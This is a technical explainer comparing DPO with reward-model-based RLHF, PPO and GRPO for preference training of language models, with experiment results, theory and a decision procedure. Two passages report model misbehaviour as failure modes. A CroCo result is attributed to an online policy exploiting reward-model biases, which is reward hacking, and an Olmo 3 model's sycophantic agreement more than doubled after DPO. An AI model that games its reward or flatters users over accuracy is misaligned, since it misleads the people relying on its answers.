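| Held-out accuracy | 50% | 67% | 70% | 71% |
| Change in preferred log-probability | 0 | −3 | −12 | −38 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | 0 | −7 | −18 | −45 |
| KL divergence on fresh samples | 0 | 6 | 20 | 52 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 60% | 56% | 44% |

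The loss and accuracy improve until the end of the run, but the text is best at the first checkpoint. After that, the log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 35, while the average margin grows only from 0.4 to 0.7.

The team suspects poor coverage and has people label 1,000 new pairs from the final policy. The implicit reward matches their labels on 53% of these pairs, compared with 71% of the held-out pairs. The new pairs might be harder to judge, so the team checks how often two raters agree. Raters agree on 77% of pairs in both sets, so that explanation is unlikely.

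The team then goes back to the 25% checkpoint and tries three ways to use 4,000 labels. Relabelling old pairs gives a win rate of 61%, labelling new pairs from the original source gives 62%, and labelling pairs from the current policy gives 68%. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the advantage of on-policy pairs is probably real. It suggests that the problem is poor coverage rather than noisy labels or too little data. If all three win rates had stayed near 60%, the team would next have collected repeated labels on sets of three responses to look for a cycle in the preferences.

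## Deciding between DPO and training with a separate reward model

When the tests point to a fault that DPO can't easily fix, a team can go back to RLHF and train a separate reward model. RLHF with PPO takes more compute than DPO because it also trains a value network, which predicts the reward an unfinished response will earn, and generates text throughout training. But the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen.

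A team choosing between DPO and a separate reward model has to decide whether to score fresh samples from the policy and which loss to train on. PPO uses the scores directly, while on-policy DPO uses them to rank pairs of samples. Many comparisons of DPO with RLHF change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which failed assumption caused a difference in results.

### Who wins when a model is too limited

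*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares DPO and training with a separate reward model by how well the resulting policies score on the RLHF objective under the true reward. The comparison assumes unlimited preference data that follows the Bradley-Terry model, with response pairs sampled from the reference model.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Result |
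|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and on-policy DPO may not catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | RLHF and offline DPO tie, but on-policy DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one can express more rewards than the other | Either can win |

The second row covers the earlier example with three responses and one parameter, where RLHF found the best policy available and DPO made the best response less likely. The third row could apply when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for instance, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. A reward model that is much smaller may simplify people's preferences before the policy can learn from them.

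The paper's experiments used GPT-2-large and a dataset about safe answers. To weaken the policy, the researchers froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was weak and worse when only the reward model was weak, as the theory predicts. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, probably because its reward model was the weaker of the two.

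The paper also attributes DPO's win over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. PPO probably wasn't optimising well in that experiment.

### When comparisons are scarce

With limited data, a policy can be harder to learn than a reward, even if the network can express both, because the policy's probability for the first word depends on everything that might follow.

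Suppose a response has two words and raters care only whether the second is "cat", so the reward is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The reference model writes "cat" half the time after "The" and a tenth of the time after "A". At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of "The" over "A" by about 5, because "The" is more likely to be followed by "cat". A reward model has to learn only that "cat" is good, but DPO's policy also has to learn how likely the reference model is to write "cat" after each first word.

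*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves this for two-token responses in which only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of the learned reward is on the order of k log d / n for a reward model and d/n for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about one-fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

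However, training this reward model requires searching over small sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. The error guarantee for a practical version is √(k log d / n). The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², which is a million comparisons for 1,000 features. At that size, the practical guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's error is about 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't prove an advantage for a reward model that people could train at scale. The paper's experiment is better evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

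Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods when the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities depend on d_P features. Leaving out constants, coverage factors and the cost of the KL penalty, the shortfall in expected reward is

- √(d_R/n) for RLHF
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

A small β makes DPO's error larger, but a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n), where d_P is the number of policy features and n is the number of comparisons. The shortfall is then also about √(d_P/n). With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, the shortfall is 0.10 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO. DPO would need 100,000 comparisons to reach 0.10. At a fixed β, DPO's estimation error falls faster as data are added, so DPO can eventually do better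 than RLHF.

Nika and colleagues also argue that RLHF has the smaller shortfall when there are more features than comparisons, which they consider the usual case for language models. But rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, and with more features than comparisons both bounds exceed 1 for any β up to 1, so they guarantee nothing. Their comparison of the two dimensions is more useful. It suggests that a reward model helps most when what people want is much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it.

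If the reward model can't express the true reward, RLHF's bound includes an error term that more data never removes. DPO can avoid this error by lowering β as the dataset grows, as long as its policy class contains the optimum. This agrees with the third row of the table.

### Why would a detour through a reward model help?

A reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and direct training reach the same optimum if their models can express the same rewards and optimisation is exact. With a reference model, the proof also requires the optimal policy to be in the policy class.

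In their experiments, online DPO nevertheless consistently outperformed offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both versions. The offline version learned directly from human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. Both versions started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

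Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Give offline DPO a second pass over the data | Following the first pass with an online round worked better |
| A stronger pull towards the reference | Use the same penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of on-policy pairs by adding prompts | The win rate barely changed |
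| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on pairs from a single model | An online round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | Test them on familiar text too | They were already more accurate there |

The test of the penalty is the weakest because the same β can allow more drift from the reference model when the preference pairs come from another source. Poor coverage could therefore still explain part of the gap.

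Their preferred explanation is that a good response is often easier to recognise than to produce. You can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging responses, and reinforcement learning can then find the complicated policy that follows from it, whereas DPO has to learn that policy directly from the comparisons.

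If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, and an online round improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary, so an accurate judge would have to know that summary. Online training brought no improvement in that test.

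Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the same number of pairs covers them much better. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may just have been inaccurate. Still, a much smaller reward model was nearly as good at picking the best summary from a set of samples, which supports the idea that the reward is simple in this task. Swamy and colleagues have a plausible explanation for at least part of the gap, but they haven't fully separated its effect from that of coverage.

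### The first head-to-head tests

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

The safety experiment gives the clearest evidence about source mismatch. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But iterative DPO's answers were much less helpful than PPO's, so fresh samples didn't remove the whole difference between the two methods.

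On programming problems, test cases determined which programs were correct, so the results can't be due to cyclic preferences or careless raters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models with 34 billion parameters.

| Method | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| Offline DPO | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 9.1 | 22.4 |

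The offline pairs for CodeContests came from the dataset's own programs, so source mismatch probably contributed to DPO's collapse. Iterative DPO reduces this mismatch, but Xu and colleagues changed other things as well. On APPS, they sampled only five programs per problem and used a solution from the dataset when none was correct. They also gradually updated PPO's reference model.

PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. With a small batch and none of the paper's improvements, it lowered the pass rate on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The tuned version reached 44.4%. A team with little experience of reinforcement learning could easily get a worse model from PPO than from DPO.

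Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with a large preference model that stood in for people. The offline policy learned directly from these labels, while the online policy learned from a smaller preference model trained on them. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better responses, and its best result was higher than offline training's on every dataset.

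To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little on three of the four datasets, although slight shuffling did no harm. It therefore seems to matter that the policy is trained on each pair while it still generates similar responses, which a single coverage ratio for the whole dataset doesn't measure.

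Tang and colleagues also found that the offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs more accurately than the online policies did, but wrote worse responses. Their comparison separates the effect of sampling from that of the loss, but it doesn't control for the amount of compute used, and the models had only 770 million parameters.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent comparison is by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO that doesn't need a value network. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each one's score, and makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

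Every method used the same rewards. A program checked the final answer for maths, and a reward model scored the responses for general chat. In semi-online DPO, the model that generated responses received the policy's latest weights only every 100 training steps for maths and every 10 for chat. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

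| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 58.9 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO used the same answer checker and reward model as the other methods, so better labels can't explain why the others did better. They probably did better because they trained on fresh samples, which correct for policy drift. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than the use of fresh samples. On the chat task, Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model for training and for choosing the best checkpoint, so some of the gain there may reflect biases that the reward model shares with the AI judge. The maths results don't have this problem.

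Fresh samples don't always help. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks, using one reward model to rate the responses. Offline DPO improved the average task score by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model. The paper attributes this to the online policy exploiting the reward model's biases. This is plausible, but an unstable training run could give the same result. If the policy was exploiting the reward model, its reward should have risen while the Danish task scores stayed flat.

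*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods by training Qwen 2.5 models with a shared code base. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with the best online method, a version of GRPO, solved 58.0% of GSM8K's school maths problems, compared with 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% after DPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods compared scored within 0.54 points of one another. None of the 19 DPO variants tested was significantly better than the original on GSM8K, so changing the loss may be a poor use of a team's time.

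GRPO's lead over DPO on GSM8K could have several causes. GRPO had no KL penalty, so it was less constrained than DPO to stay close to the reference model, and it used two GPUs where DPO used one. The test also rejected correct answers in the wrong format, so part of GRPO's lead may come from learning the format. Two other online methods did worse than DPO, and one of them solved only 5.2% of the problems. At 7 billion parameters, DPO reached 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%, but Li ran no reinforcement learning at that size.

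In other tests, the final scores hardly differ. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores of 6.45 for DPO, 6.36 for GRPO and 6.23 for PPO on Llama-3.2-3B. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored highest at 4.94, followed by DPO at 4.70 and GRPO at 4.69. These differences are too small and inconsistent to be a reason to prefer one method.

### Where developers use DPO now

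Many developers now use both methods. *WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of modern post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. DPO usually comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

The open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI follow this order. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers applied DPO to on-policy preference data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same stages but uses DPO more to improve the model's abilities, including its reasoning, than to match human preferences.

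Most of Olmo 3's pairs don't involve human judgements. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three sets:

- 125,000 pairs with a preferred response from a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters and a rejected one from a Qwen model of 0.6 billion
- 125,000 pairs chosen by a GPT judge
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns

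The first set assumes that a clear difference in quality is useful even if the preferred response isn't excellent. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model without using any model above 3 billion parameters to write or judge responses, and found little loss in performance. Pan and colleagues, however, found that the quality of the preferred response mattered more than the gap. Both results may hold, because Pan and colleagues varied the pairs within a dataset, while the delta-learning experiment changed a whole training recipe.

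Training on pairs like those in the first set also reinforces the strong model's other habits, which may have happened with Olmo 3. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement that puts flattering the user ahead of accuracy) more than doubled, and it stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the strong–weak pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

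Other developers use DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) reports two DPO stages, one on a broad mix of preferences and one on synthetic research tasks. The developers chose DPO over a separate fine-tuning stage because fine-tuning quickly damaged the model's general abilities. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one pass of offline DPO with length normalisation, after the model had learned from a stronger teacher and before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning eventually became unstable at the developers' high learning rate, so they added short fine-tuning stages to steady it.

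Reinforcement learning can also take too much compute to be practical, because it needs fresh samples during training. An AI agent doing online research may take many steps to produce each one. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes training such an agent with DPO on about 21,000 preference pairs collected in advance.

Reasoning models are a major reason for the wider move to reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to its success in training models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. A program can often check answers to maths and code problems. Teams can then score unlimited fresh samples without people or a learned reward model, which removes DPO's main practical advantage over RLHF.

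### How to decide

A separate reward model helps with only some of the faults that the earlier tests can find.

| Finding from the earlier tests | Would a separate reward model help? |
|---|---|
| The pairs don't cover what the policy now writes | Yes, if it judges the new responses accurately |
| There are few comparisons and the reward seems simple | Probably |
| The policy can't express the reward | Yes, if the reward model can. AuxDPO is an alternative for a fixed dataset |
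| Labels are noisy or share a bias | No, because it learns the same errors |
| Preferences are cyclic or divided | No, if it also gives each response a single score |
| The reference strongly favours worse responses | No, because RLHF has the same optimum |

For the last three, the team should first fix the labels, the preference model or the reference. After that, a sensible order is as follows.

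1. **See whether a program can check the answers.** If it can, train on fresh samples with GRPO or semi-online DPO. First check how often the starting model succeeds, because a prompt teaches neither method anything if every sampled answer is right or every one is wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If most problems are this hard, start with fine-tuning or offline DPO.

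2. **If no program can check them, run offline DPO on the existing pairs.** It's cheap, and later methods need a baseline. Judge samples from early checkpoints and keep the best one.

3. **Test the judge on the policy's own responses.** Train a reward model on the existing comparisons, or choose an available one. Have people label about 400 pairs sampled from the DPO policy, and compare their choices with those of the judge and of DPO's implicit reward. At 70% agreement, each figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so ignore a lead of one or two points. Check separately for biases such as a preference for long answers.

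4. **Let the judge's accuracy and the label budget determine the next step.** If the judge is clearly better than DPO's implicit reward, use it to label fresh pairs for a round of DPO. If it isn't, but there is money for human labels, spend it on pairs from the current policy. With neither a good judge nor a label budget, keep the offline DPO model.

5. **Increase the sampling frequency only while people prefer the results.** If one round helps, try semi-online DPO, and keep checking the judge against people's labels.

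6. **Try PPO or GRPO if semi-online DPO stops improving, or if the policy can't express the reward.** Give both methods the same judge, starting model and number of generated responses, and tune both. If PPO or GRPO doesn't win under those conditions, the extra complexity isn't worth it.
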